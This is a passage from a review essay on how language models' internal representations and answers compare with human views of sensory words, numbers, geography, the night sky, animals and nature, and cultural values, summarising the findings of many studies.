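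The models gave sensory and motor answers about as often as people did, but for different words. If people mention sights and sounds mostly for "art" and a model mentions them equally often but mostly for "theory", the totals match but the correlation across words is low. Averaged over the four categories, the highest correlation between a model and people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. For sensory and motor answers alone, no model exceeded 0.35. Larger models did no better than small ones, and the models' answers were closer to one another than to people's.

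Several features of the test could have exaggerated the difference, and Chlapanis and colleagues checked most of them:

- The original participants were German speakers, while the models worked from English translations. A second experiment, whose words and human answers were both in English, gave nearly the same result, with at most 0.37 on abstract words against 0.92 between people.
- The model that sorted the answers makes mistakes. Re-sorting by hand changed the correlations by only about 0.01 on average.
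- Four answers may be too few to reach inner states. Asking for 8 or 12 helped slightly at best.
- The ratings covered other words and categories. On the 93 words and three categories that both tests shared, the models reached 78 per cent of the agreement between people when rating and 32 per cent when producing words freely.

The gap is smaller for concrete words, where the models' correlations with people ranged from 0.36 to 0.53. Post-training may contribute to the gap. Two base models scored 0.41 and 0.45 in a format they could follow, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 for their post-trained versions. However, the example answers in the prompt influenced the base models more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Training an assistant to give informative answers may also make it less likely than a person to write "joy" beside "sympathy".

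Chlapanis and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, to see whether the information was present inside them. For most of the rated features, including sensory ones on which the models' own ratings were poor, they found at least one internal feature whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. In the smaller model, for example, one internal feature was active mainly for food and taste. Selecting the best match from many candidates inflates these correlations, but with 751 words it could not produce one of 0.6 by chance.

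The internal features also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers held a sensory feature at a high value in the smaller model, the share of sensory and motor answers rose by about 5 percentage points. This didn't close the gap with people, because turning up a feature adds sensory answers whether or not people would give them for the same words. Many of the features also responded to words outside their category. The findings cover two closely related models, but they suggest that a model can have learned more than a poor rating indicates.

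### Prompts to "see" or "hear"

A prompt can bring out some of this unused information. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave Qwen3 models, which had learned only from text, captions of pictures and sounds. Some prompts asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, some to imagine hearing it, and some did neither. The model then wrote a continuation of 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its vectors over all layers and all the new tokens. They compared the result with a model that had learned only from images and another that had learned only from sounds, using the test of shared nearest neighbours from the work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. (Isola and Cheung had worked on that too.)

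When the largest model was prompted to see, its agreement with the image model rose and its agreement with the sound model fell. Prompting it to hear had the opposite effect. One caption names the dish "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the prompt to see, the model described fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other plates of food.

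The effect depends on what the model writes. Adding a cue reduced the agreement when the researchers took the vectors from the prompt and caption, before the model had written anything. Rewriting the continuations without sensory words also reduced it, as did adding random visual words to the captions, so the descriptions have to suit the scene. Koepke and colleagues' longer captions had a similar effect, but here the model writes the extra description itself. Their objection about fine detail also applies, because this test used collections of only about 1,000 items.

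Larger models responded more strongly to the cues. Small models tended to treat every caption as visual, even when it described a sound, possibly because people write much more about what they see than about what they hear. The wording of a cue also matters. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to recall moments when they had "personally experienced" an abstract concept, their answers became less like people's.

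Wang and colleagues also tested whether prompting a model to see helps it answer questions about pictures from captions alone. Accuracy rose from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent over 2,334 questions, but the prompt did not improve arithmetic or translation. A model with vision had written the captions, so the text-only model was making slightly better use of another system's descriptions.

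## Whether models represent numbers, places and stars as human observers do

As with colour, people's view of numbers, places and stars is arranged differently from the things themselves. Whole numbers are evenly spaced, but people judge larger ones as closer together. A kilometre is the same length everywhere, but people write far more about some regions than others. Stars lie at very different distances from Earth, but to someone looking up they appear as points on the inside of a sphere. Researchers can check whether a model's vectors follow the actual arrangement or the human view of it.

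### The mental number line

In 1834 Ernst Heinrich Weber proposed that the smallest difference people can notice between two magnitudes is a fixed proportion of the magnitude:

ΔS / S = k

Here S is the magnitude, ΔS is the smallest noticeable difference and k is the Weber fraction. For judgements of number, k is usually between 0.10 and 0.25. Someone with a fraction of 0.2 can just tell 10 dots from 12, or 100 from 120. Gustav Fechner argued in 1860 that sensation therefore grows with the logarithm of the magnitude. This Weber–Fechner law seems to extend to written numbers, since people choose the larger of two digits faster when the digits are further apart.

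Psychologists describe this as a logarithmic mental number line, on which the position of a number n is log n. Using natural logarithms, the gaps between two pairs of neighbours are:

- from 2 to 3: log 3 − log 2 = log 1.5 = 0.405
- from 102 to 103: log 103 − log 102 = log 1.0098 = 0.0098

On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 2 and 3 is more than 40 times as wide as the gap between 102 and 103, and 153 is as far from 102 as 3 is from 2. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues note in *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) that young children and people with little schooling tend to place numbers this way, and that schooling evens out the spacing.

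They looked for the same compression in six language models. They took groups of numbers around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and gave the models prompts such as "7=7, 95=95, 1003=1003, 102=". They recorded the vector at the last equals sign, where the model was about to repeat the number, and placed all the vectors on a single line. With even spacing, each gap between groups would be 10 times as wide as the one before. With logarithmic spacing the gaps would be equal, a growth factor of 1. The researchers chose the line in two ways, either as the direction along which the vectors varied most or as the direction that best predicted the numbers:

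| Model | Growth factor, direction of most variation | Growth factor, direction fitted to the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The first method gives roughly logarithmic spacing or even stronger compression. The second gives weaker compression, and none in Mistral, though that figure is very uncertain. The first method is the fairer test, because the second fits a line to evenly spaced targets, which pulls the points towards even spacing. But the first method may pick up the length of numbers rather than their size. A number gains a digit each time it grows tenfold, so a model that tracked only length would also produce a logarithmic line. When AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random strings of letters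 of similar length, Pythia's line was almost as well ordered and just as compressed.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the distances between models' representations of each pair of numbers, instead of their positions on one line. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both post-trained, read 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity". In all 16 of the later layers of both models, the distances matched the differences between the numbers' logarithms better than the differences between the numbers themselves. In Llama's best layers, the logarithms explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation, while plain differences explained 14 to 32 per cent. The length of the numbers is a less likely explanation here, because Llama reads 25 of the 26 as single tokens. The base model had the same spacing, so the spacing comes from pretraining.

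Weber's law concerns judgements, and the models differed in theirs. Cacioli asked them which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75 per cent of the time when the quantities differed by 5 per cent, and 89 per cent of the time when one was three times the other. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, similar to a person's, although the plausible range ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio. Both models also spaced durations and lengths logarithmically, but they compared them no better than chance. However, those questions mixed units such as days and years.

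Cacioli also shifted the vectors along the direction of size. In Llama's fifth layer, this changed the answers about four times as much as a shift in a random direction did. In a later layer, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, it changed them barely more than a random shift did. The clearest number line in a model may therefore have little effect on its comparisons.

### Common numbers and exact digits

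A model could acquire logarithmic spacing without inheriting any human number sense, because people write small numbers more often than large ones. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how. Suppose a model has to fit all numbers on a line of fixed length, can read positions only to a limited precision, and gains most from telling common numbers apart. The best arrangement gives each number space in proportion to its frequency p:

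position of n = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(n)

The gap between 2 and 3 is then p(3), and the gap between 102 and 103 is p(103). If frequency falls as 1/n, the number 3 is about 34 times as common as 103 (103/3), so its gap is about 34 times as wide. This spacing is close to that of the logarithmic line, because a sum of 1/n grows like log n.

Cacioli found that in half a million web documents, a number's frequency falls more slowly, roughly as 1/n^0.77. That makes 3 only about 15 times as common as 103, so the formula predicts milder compression than the models showed. Frequency may therefore explain only part of the compression, though the formula describes an idealised model and the documents only approximate the models' training data.

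Cacioli also tested 26 nouns with roughly the same frequencies as the numbers. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings and had little to do with how common they were. So frequency alone doesn't arrange words in a line, but it could still determine the spacing between words that a model already treats as quantities. Frequency also depends partly on human psychology. People may write small numbers more often because small groups are more common, or because small numbers are easier to grasp.

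Models can usually tell 102 from 103 easily, which would be hard if they placed numbers only on a logarithmic line. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports that models always picked the larger of two numbers written in the same notation. But a probe that read the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B's vectors had a typical error of 2.3 per cent on simple prompts and 19 per cent on scientific papers. The numbers 102 and 103 differ by only 1 per cent, so the models must also hold a more exact representation.

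Cacioli cites a 2025 finding by Levy and Geva that models represent each digit of a number on its own circle from 0 to 9. In such a code, 102 and 103 differ as clearly as 2 and 3 do. Cacioli estimates that size on its own explains 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances between number representations, and the number of digits only 8 to 15 per cent. However, the digit count doesn't capture which digits a number contains, and most of the larger test numbers were round, such as 300 or 500.

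Models also encode how large a number is, as well as its digits. Wu and colleagues examined 17 models and found, in every one, single units that respond most strongly to a particular quantity, as some neurons in primate brains do. In several model families, many of these units responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen". But models don't always use such information. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered correctly only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, although the right answer could be decoded from their vectors with a probe at least 93 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 94 per cent.

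On balance, the number results favour an explanation from text statistics over an inherited number sense. This resembles the co-occurrence view, but the statistic here is how often each number appears, which the theory of months and years adjusts for. The results don't count against the convergence view, because any learner with limited precision would benefit from the same compression. Cacioli acknowledges that settling the matter would require training models on text with altered number frequencies. If the spacing became even when 103 appeared as often as 3, frequency would be the cause. If it stayed logarithmic, the cause would have to be the notation or how people write about quantities.

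### Maps of places

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2. They gave it the names of 39,585 places and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the vector of its name's last token. On places left out of the probes' training, the probes explained 88 per cent of the variation in position for the smallest model and 91 per cent for the largest. The predictions formed recognisable continents when plotted. Wu and colleagues have since found a rougher map, based on 45 cities, in all 17 of their models.

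Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the probe itself could produce such a map. Suppose a model's vectors recorded only which country each place is in. The probe could still learn to assign a latitude of 46 to anything French and −25 to anything Australian, which would put every place near the middle of its country. To test this, they trained probes leaving out one country at a time. The probes tended to place the missing country in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, which they considered weak evidence that the model represents space itself.

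Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, compared the same places with older word embeddings, which reflect only co-occurrence. One set had a vector for each word, and another had a vector for each Wikipedia article:

| What the probe read | Latitude explained | Longitude explained | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the words in the name | 48% | 55% | 3,480 km |
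| One vector per Wikipedia article | 79% | 79% | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 77% | 81% | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% | 90% | 758 km |

A predictor given only each place's country explained 96 to 97 per cent. Most of Llama-2's advantage over the word embeddings came from putting places in the right country. It ordered places within countries only weakly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every probe did worse than guessing the average position. The models do contain some finer detail. After Barenholtz removed everything that country labels could predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of about 0.5.

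The word embeddings also suggest where the map comes from. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to American universities such as Purdue and Baylor, though none of these words states a longitude. Karkada and colleagues extend their theory of months and years to maps by assuming that places appear together less often the farther apart they are. In 2012 Louwerse and Benesh even predicted the positions of places in the fictional Middle-earth from word co-occurrences in *The Lord of the Rings*. A good map in a model's vectors therefore doesn't prove that the model has got beyond what people wrote.

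Language models tend to represent the locations of places more precisely in well-documented regions. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, trained probes on models of many sizes. For Pythia-1B, errors were smallest around the latitudes of North America and Europe, and large in South America, South Asia and Oceania. In most sizes of Pythia, errors were smaller for places in countries that a sample of the training text named more often, though the correlation was mild. A place's population made no difference. Larger models were more accurate on every continent, but the relative inequality between countries grew. For example, if the error fell from 10 to 4 in one country and from 20 to 12 in another, both would have improved, but the second country's error would have gone from twice the first's to three times.

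Some of this unevenness could come from the probe, which was trained on places with widely read Wikipedia articles. These places are probably concentrated in the same well-documented regions. But two studies that used other methods also found unevenness. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, tested models on texts from known locations and found that they performed much better for some populations than for others, a difference that economic and geographic factors did not fully explain. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, found that models' associations between countries matched physical geography surprisingly well, but that this knowledge varied with the language.

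The maps fit the co-occurrence view best. They also give the inheritance view some support, because their precision varies partly with what people write about. The convergence view can explain why the continents are in the right places, but so can the other two, because people mostly write accurately about geography. A better test would use pairs of places whose distance doesn't match how often they are mentioned together. Towns on either side of the border between North and South Korea are close together but probably seldom appear in the same passage, while London and Sydney are far apart and often do. If larger models represented the distances between such places more accurately, that would support the convergence view.

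### The sky as seen from Earth

A flat map drawn from latitude and longitude splits the Pacific between its left and right edges. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for signs that a Google embedding model joins the two sides. They defined an east–west axis from a few example places and ranked the rest along it. On the route from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan, about 92 per cent of pairs of cities were in the right order. This is only a hint that the model joins the two sides, because a model that could merely tell Asian cities from American ones would produce much of the same order.

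The sky is a better test of whether models represent a sphere, and it also involves a point of view, because stars that appear close together from near the Sun can be far apart in space. Sirius and Adhara appear near each other in the constellation Canis Major, but Sirius is about 9 light years away and Adhara about 400.

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is" and "in star atlases X lies close to", and recorded the vector of the last token. They reduced the vectors to the eight directions with the most variation, then predicted each object's position on a sphere using a simple formula fitted to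 all the other objects.

This worked well in six of the seven models. At the best layers, the predictions explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, and the median error fell to between 12 and 21 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for random guesses. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the predictions placed objects in roughly the right part of the sky. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although it gave the coordinates of over 70 per cent of the objects to within one degree when the researchers asked for them directly.

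Berdnikov and Liokumovich then checked whether the apparent sphere was a flat star chart. Astronomers record positions as right ascension and declination, which correspond to longitude and latitude. On a flat chart, two stars with right ascensions of 1 and 359 degrees would be at opposite edges, even if they were almost side by side in the sky. The researchers calculated how much each coordinate of a sphere and of a flat chart contributed to the distances between the models' vectors. Right ascension, the coordinate that creates the edge, contributed nothing, while the sphere's coordinates contributed strongly.

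They also looked for a three-dimensional map, in which distant stars would lie farther from the centre. The correlations with real distance were weak and differed from model to model, and only Llama's reached even marginal significance. Distance from the centre varied instead with the type of object, with constellations farther out and stars closer in. The models therefore represented the stars by their direction from Earth, without consistently encoding their distance.

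The prompts account for much of what looks like a human standpoint inside the models. They were about what is close to an object in the night sky, which depends on the view from Earth. The researchers had also begun with more varied prompts and kept the kind that worked best. With general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the sphere disappeared almost completely from the eight strongest directions and was weak even in the top 32. The models seem to produce the sky map when a sentence requires it, rather than use it as their standard picture of the stars.

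The missing distances are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Berdnikov and Liokumovich looked for distance only in the part of the vectors that represented the sphere, and only with prompts where distance was irrelevant. A model could store the distance to Sirius in another direction of the vector space and use it when a question required it.

Models could also have learned the sphere from star catalogues, which list positions in the same Earth-centred frame, without any descriptions by stargazers. Models that reason before answering could state most of the coordinates to within a degree, far more precisely than their vectors represent them. A model that learned from catalogues would still inherit the viewpoint of an observer on Earth, but it would do so through astronomy, much as GPT-4 seems to have learned about consonants from phonetics.

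Of the three cases, the stars support the inheritance view most strongly, because their apparent arrangement on a sphere depends on where the observers live. The inheritance is modest, since a camera on Earth would record the same arrangement. Names of neighbouring stars probably also occur together in text, which would explain the sphere under the co-occurrence view, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave that question open.

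Different prompts could test how much models rely on the view from Earth. Researchers could ask which star a spacecraft leaving Sirius would reach first, and check whether the stars' vectors are then arranged by distance in space. If they are, the models would represent the stars' positions both in the sky and in space, and use whichever fits the question. If Adhara's vector stayed close to that of Sirius, the view from Earth would be influencing answers to a question where it is irrelevant.

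## How models value animals and nature relative to humans

Writing about animals and nature reflects a human viewpoint, and it often also implies a ranking of value, usually with people at the top.

"Anthropocentric bias" here means this kind of human-centred outlook in a model's vectors or answers. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use the same phrase for the habit, among researchers, of judging models by human standards. A researcher with this habit may overlook an ability because the model doesn't exercise it as a person would.

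### Concern and value in everyday English

Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. In *Speciesism in everyday language*, Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022) looked for it in seven sets of word embeddings. Their training text included telephone conversations, film scripts, old books, tweets, Wikipedia and about 100 billion words of news.

They used the word-association test to give each word for a human or an animal two scores. The concern score contrasted words such as "care" and "sympathy" with words such as "apathy" and "neglect", and the value score contrasted words such as "precious" with words such as "worthless". The table shows how far words for humans scored above words for each group of animals, in standard deviations:

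| Animals | Concern | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pets and horses | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Appealing wild animals, such as dolphins | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Food animals, such as pigs | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| Unappealing wild animals, such as snakes | 0.83 | 1.07 |

Every difference except the 0.26 was statistically significant. So in everyday English, pets are about as close to words of concern as people are, but people are closer to words of value. Pets scored above food animals on both measures, and above dolphins and other appealing wild animals on concern but not on value. For comparison, Leach and colleagues scored words for worthless objects, such as "junk" and "debris". Humans scored 1.35 above these on value, not much more than the 1.07 for snakes and frogs.

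The concern score doesn't distinguish those who give care from those who receive it. "Woman" may be closer to "caring" than "snake" is because women look after others. Food animals even scored higher on concern than appealing wild animals, perhaps because farmers care for livestock in the practical sense. Some animal names also have other meanings, since "bear" is a verb and a "bat" can be sports equipment. The value scores are less likely to confuse giving care with receiving it, and they show a clearer gap between humans and animals.

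### The same ranking in early language models

Grammar reflects a similar ranking. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2024) describes a 2022 study that counted pronouns in English Wikipedia. Writers referred to most animals with "which" or "that" more often than with "who", but "who" was relatively common for dogs and cats. The study also tested masked language models, which fill in a missing word. Google's BERT completed sentences of the form "It is a pig that is ___" with "slaughtered" for pigs, chickens and turkeys.

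Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues found in *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) that flattering adjectives such as "friendly" and "brave" were closest to words for humans, followed by words for animals such as dogs and dolphins, and furthest from words for farm animals. They also asked GPT-3 what various animals are good for. It listed companionship, hunting, herding and protection for dogs, and pork, bacon, ham and sausages for pigs. The prompt made such answers more likely, because "good for" implies a use and one of the sample answers gave meat as a use of sheep.

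They also tested Delphi, a language model specialised in moral verdicts. It labelled killing a cat as wrong and killing a pig as okay, but killing a pig on the street as cruel. It also labelled "killing animals" as wrong and "killing farmed animals" as okay. Many people hold both opinions, and Delphi was trained on people's moral judgements.

### Recognising speciesism without condemning it

Later models could identify speciesism but usually did not judge it wrong. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 first-person remarks, such as praise for a pair of buffalo-hide boots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the remarks and people checked them. The models classified each remark as speciesist or not, and as morally wrong or acceptable. On average, they labelled 86 per cent of the remarks speciesist but only 34 per cent wrong.

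The models condemned 49 per cent of the remarks about fur, 38 per cent of those about hunting, 30 per cent of those about leather and 28 per cent of those about meat. This order follows Western custom, in which fur is controversial and meat is normal. What happens to the animals explains the order less well, because they die in every case, though a meat-eater could argue that people need food more than fur coats.

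The 86 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the models recognise speciesism, because every remark in the set was speciesist. A model that applied the label to everything would have scored 100 per cent. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison. Since most people eat meat, a model that condemns 28 per cent of remarks about it may well be stricter than the public. Newer models were not consistently stricter than older ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4 condemned 30, 19 and 21 per cent of the remarks, respectively.

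Models treated farm animals and other animals more differently when they wrote freely. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models went along with the phrase 59 per cent of the time on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but objected or refused 95 per cent of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin.

### Species or mental capacity

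If models had simply absorbed the average person's attitudes, they should answer questionnaires about animals as the average person does. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven models three tests that psychologists had already used with people in the United States, and the answers differed in both directions:

- On a scale of agreement with speciesist statements, from 1 to 7, people averaged about 3.6. The models averaged between 1.8 and 3.3, so they expressed less speciesism than people.
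- In another test, two boats were sinking, one with people aboard and one with dogs or pigs, and a rescuer could save only one. The models nearly always saved a single person, even at the cost of 100 animals. This preference was stronger than that of adults, and far stronger than that of children aged five to nine.
- In the last test, a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was medicine for one. People favoured the human whatever the two patients' mental capacities. When the capacities were equal, all seven models chose the midpoint of the scale, which meant no preference. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacity, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two chose the midpoint.

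Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. On this reading, the models save the person from the boat because they assume that people have greater capacities than dogs or pigs. But the medicine dilemmas gave the models little information besides capacity, which may have prompted them to use it. Nobody has checked whether they would give the same weight to an irrelevant trait, such as eye colour, if a dilemma drew attention to it. The models may also have recognised the questionnaires, which were probably in their training data.

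These results are evidence that models don't inherit the average person's attitudes, but models could still inherit attitudes from text, because the people who write about a subject are seldom a fair sample of the public. Philosophers have written a good deal about humans and animals of equal mental capacity, and many argue that species alone shouldn't matter. Cooks, farmers and food companies write much of the text about pigs. A model could therefore learn one outlook from moral philosophy and another from recipes, and its answers could reflect either one depending on the question. Post-training could also have moved the models' explicit opinions away from the public's.

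An experiment by Takeshita and Rzepka supports the idea that models can answer from more than one outlook. They gave GPT-4 163 sentences about ordinary uses of animals, such as eating chicken liver, and asked whether each action was wrong. It answered yes for one. When they prompted it to consider anti-speciesism and veganism, it answered yes for 101.

### GPT-4o on animals, land and water

A human-centred outlook can show in a model's plain descriptions as well as in its answers to moral questions. Grasso, Locci and Di Caro (2025), in *Towards Addressing Anthropocentric Bias in Large Language Models*, studied how GPT-4o writes about animals, trees, soil, mountains, rivers and the sea. They prompted it with questions ("What are animals for?"), requests for descriptions ("Provide a description of chickens") and unfinished sentences ("rivers are..."). Each prompt had a neutral version, one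 that asked for a human-centred viewpoint and one that asked for a nature-centred viewpoint.

From the answers they compiled a glossary of 424 human-centred terms, such as "meat", "fur", "skiing" and "recreational fishing", and counted how often the terms appeared. Grasso and Locci, in *A Multilingual Investigation of Anthropocentrism in GPT-4o*, repeated the study in Italian and German. The table gives the glossary's share of all words, leaving out function words such as "the":

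| Language | Nature-centred prompt | Neutral prompt | Human-centred prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29.7% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Italian | 13.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| German | 14.3% | 21.3% | 35.1% |

Both studies conclude that GPT-4o is human-centred by default. Grasso and Locci describe the neutral Italian answers as closer to the human-centred ones, but by their figures these answers are closer to the nature-centred ones. The neutral share is 12 percentage points above the nature-centred share and 18 below the human-centred share. The neutral answers are also closer to the nature-centred ones in German and, by a small margin, in English.

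The absolute percentages mean little because the glossary probably includes many ordinary words. It matched almost a third of the words in English answers that deliberately took nature's side. The researchers also chose the Italian and German terms from the most frequent phrases in the human-centred answers, which guarantees those answers a high score. English had the highest share of glossary terms under all three kinds of prompt, so its lead may reflect the glossary more than any difference in outlook between languages.

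GPT-4o's answers are better evidence. Asked in English what animals are for, it put food for humans among the first functions it listed. It described rivers first as sources of water for drinking, farming and transport. For trees and the sea, it began with ecology and mentioned timber, food and trade later. In Italian it described soil mainly in terms of farming and building, and in German it credited predators with controlling pests. But the question "What are animals for?" assumes that animals have a purpose, and a human is asking it, so answers about human uses might just reflect what the questioner seemed to want to know.

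### Inside the models

Only the word-embedding findings concern internal representations, and word embeddings are much simpler than large language models. The results on BERT, GPT-3, Delphi, SpeciesismBench, the dilemmas and GPT-4o's wording show what models output about animals, but not whether a model's vectors rank a pig below a dog before the model is asked about their worth.

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether models treat harm to animals differently from harm to humans. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes six probes, each trained to detect one kind of moral content, such as care versus harm or fairness versus cheating. Their directions overlapped somewhat, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, but remained distinct. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering models along such directions.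 Both papers deal with morality in general. To apply their methods to animals, a researcher could describe the same injury to a child, a dog and a pig, and compare how far each description lies towards harm on the care-versus-harm direction. The researcher could then steer the model to test whether any difference affects its advice.

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) seems to be the closest existing work on animals. It reports that steering models along an internal direction connected with claims to be conscious also changed their answers about the capacities of animals. Those answers concern what animals can feel or do, and don't establish how much the models think animals matter.

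Training experiments give more direct evidence that text can change these valuations. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one group of models on documents favouring animal welfare and another on documents about urban density. The first group scored 55.7 per cent on a test of concern for animals, against 44.8 per cent for the second. The first group also showed more compassion towards humans, though its training documents never mentioned them.

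The style of writing about animals also affects how models value them. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, trained a small Llama model on passages about animal welfare that differed in style. Confident assertions and explicit moral vocabulary strengthened its preference for reasoning that favoured animals, while hedged language and concrete sensory description weakened it. The largest effects were smaller in a bigger model, and 100 passages of advocacy are a poor proxy for pretraining. Still, the experiments support the inheritance view's causal claim, which studies of finished models can't test.

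### A bias to correct or a defensible priority

Hagendorff and colleagues, who include the philosopher Peter Singer, want developers to correct how models value animals. They argue that similar interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species. Pigs have much the same capacities and interests as dogs, so a model that treats killing a pig as normal and killing a dog as an outrage makes an arbitrary distinction. They concede that such a model accurately reflects what most people think and do, but developers already try to keep racist and sexist views out of models, however common those views are in text. Building a custom into widely used software may also make it harder to change. Takeshita and Rzepka add that a model that takes meat-eating for granted serves vegans badly.

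Others can reply that putting humans first is reasonable. Jotautaitė and colleagues also want less speciesism in models, but they list reasons for saving the person in the boat that don't depend on species alone. People usually live longer than dogs or pigs, so they have more future well-being to lose. They may also have dependants or go on to benefit others. Takeshita and Rzepka acknowledge that some philosophers defend speciesism itself. Others can also question who should decide, since a chatbot that reproached everyone who asked for a chicken recipe would be pressing a minority's ethics on people who hadn't asked for moral advice.

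These replies justify ranking humans above animals better than they justify ranking dogs above pigs. Owners have duties to their own dogs, but those duties don't justify a model protecting dogs in general while helping with the slaughter of pigs. Ranking dogs above pigs is the most likely of the models' valuations to be an inherited custom, and the hardest to defend on other grounds.

The problem with how models describe land and water is mostly omission. GPT-4o's Italian answers about what soil is for largely left out carbon storage and biodiversity, which makes them incomplete even for a reader who values soil only for its usefulness to people. Mentioning farming is reasonable, since people who ask what soil is for often want to hear about it.

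## Whose culture is represented inside the models

Most societies rank people above animals, but they differ over when to open a present, how to address an older colleague and whether to accept a second helping. Some societies have produced far more of the text that models learn from. If models inherit assumptions from text, they are likely to treat the customs of those societies as normal.

### Answers closest to the West

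In 2023 Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA, a test made from international opinion surveys. By default, their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of the language's speakers. In *Which Humans?*, also from 2023, Atari and colleagues found that the greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people.

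Models from early 2026 still lean toward individualism. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini responded to personal dilemmas set in ten countries. On average, the responses were more individualist than the answers people in those countries gave to the World Values Survey, and the gap for Nigeria was more than twice the average. Japan was the exception, with responses that were less individualist than the survey answers, apparently because the models relied on an old stereotype. Using the local language made Claude's responses more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and left GPT-5.4's about the same.

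Other work also finds that the language of a prompt changes a model's answers without matching them to the views of that language's speakers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that political answers shift with the language, but that no language leans consistently in one direction across 14 topics. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that several models rated purity higher in English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. This is the opposite of the expected shift, because low purity ratings are typical of the Western lean in models' moral judgements. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that even models built for Arabic favour Western cultural references over Arab ones in Arabic tasks.

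Part of the Western pattern may come from the surveys used to measure it. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a map of cultural values in 2024, and all five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a nationality in the prompt improved the match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries in later versions, but did not remove the default. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeated the exercise with models of American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese origin, and every model that could be placed landed in the same half of the map. The paper attributes this more to the survey, which was ten questions in English, than to the training text. But models showed a similar lean on the personal dilemmas, which didn't use those questions, so the survey probably doesn't explain all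 of it.

A model can give an answer that suits the wrong country for two different reasons. It may lack information, perhaps because few people have written about Algerian school lunches. Or it may have the information and still answer by another country's customs, because nothing in the prompt pointed to the right ones or something outweighed them. More text about Algeria would supply missing information, but it might not change a tendency to answer as an American would. A survey answer looks the same in either case, so researchers have begun to examine the models' internal representations.

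### From topic to culture to answer

Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *CulTrace*, turned the vectors of three small open models into ordinary sentences, one layer at a time. The method has four steps:

1. The model receives a question such as "What is a common school cafeteria food in Ethiopia?", followed by an instruction to answer with a single term.
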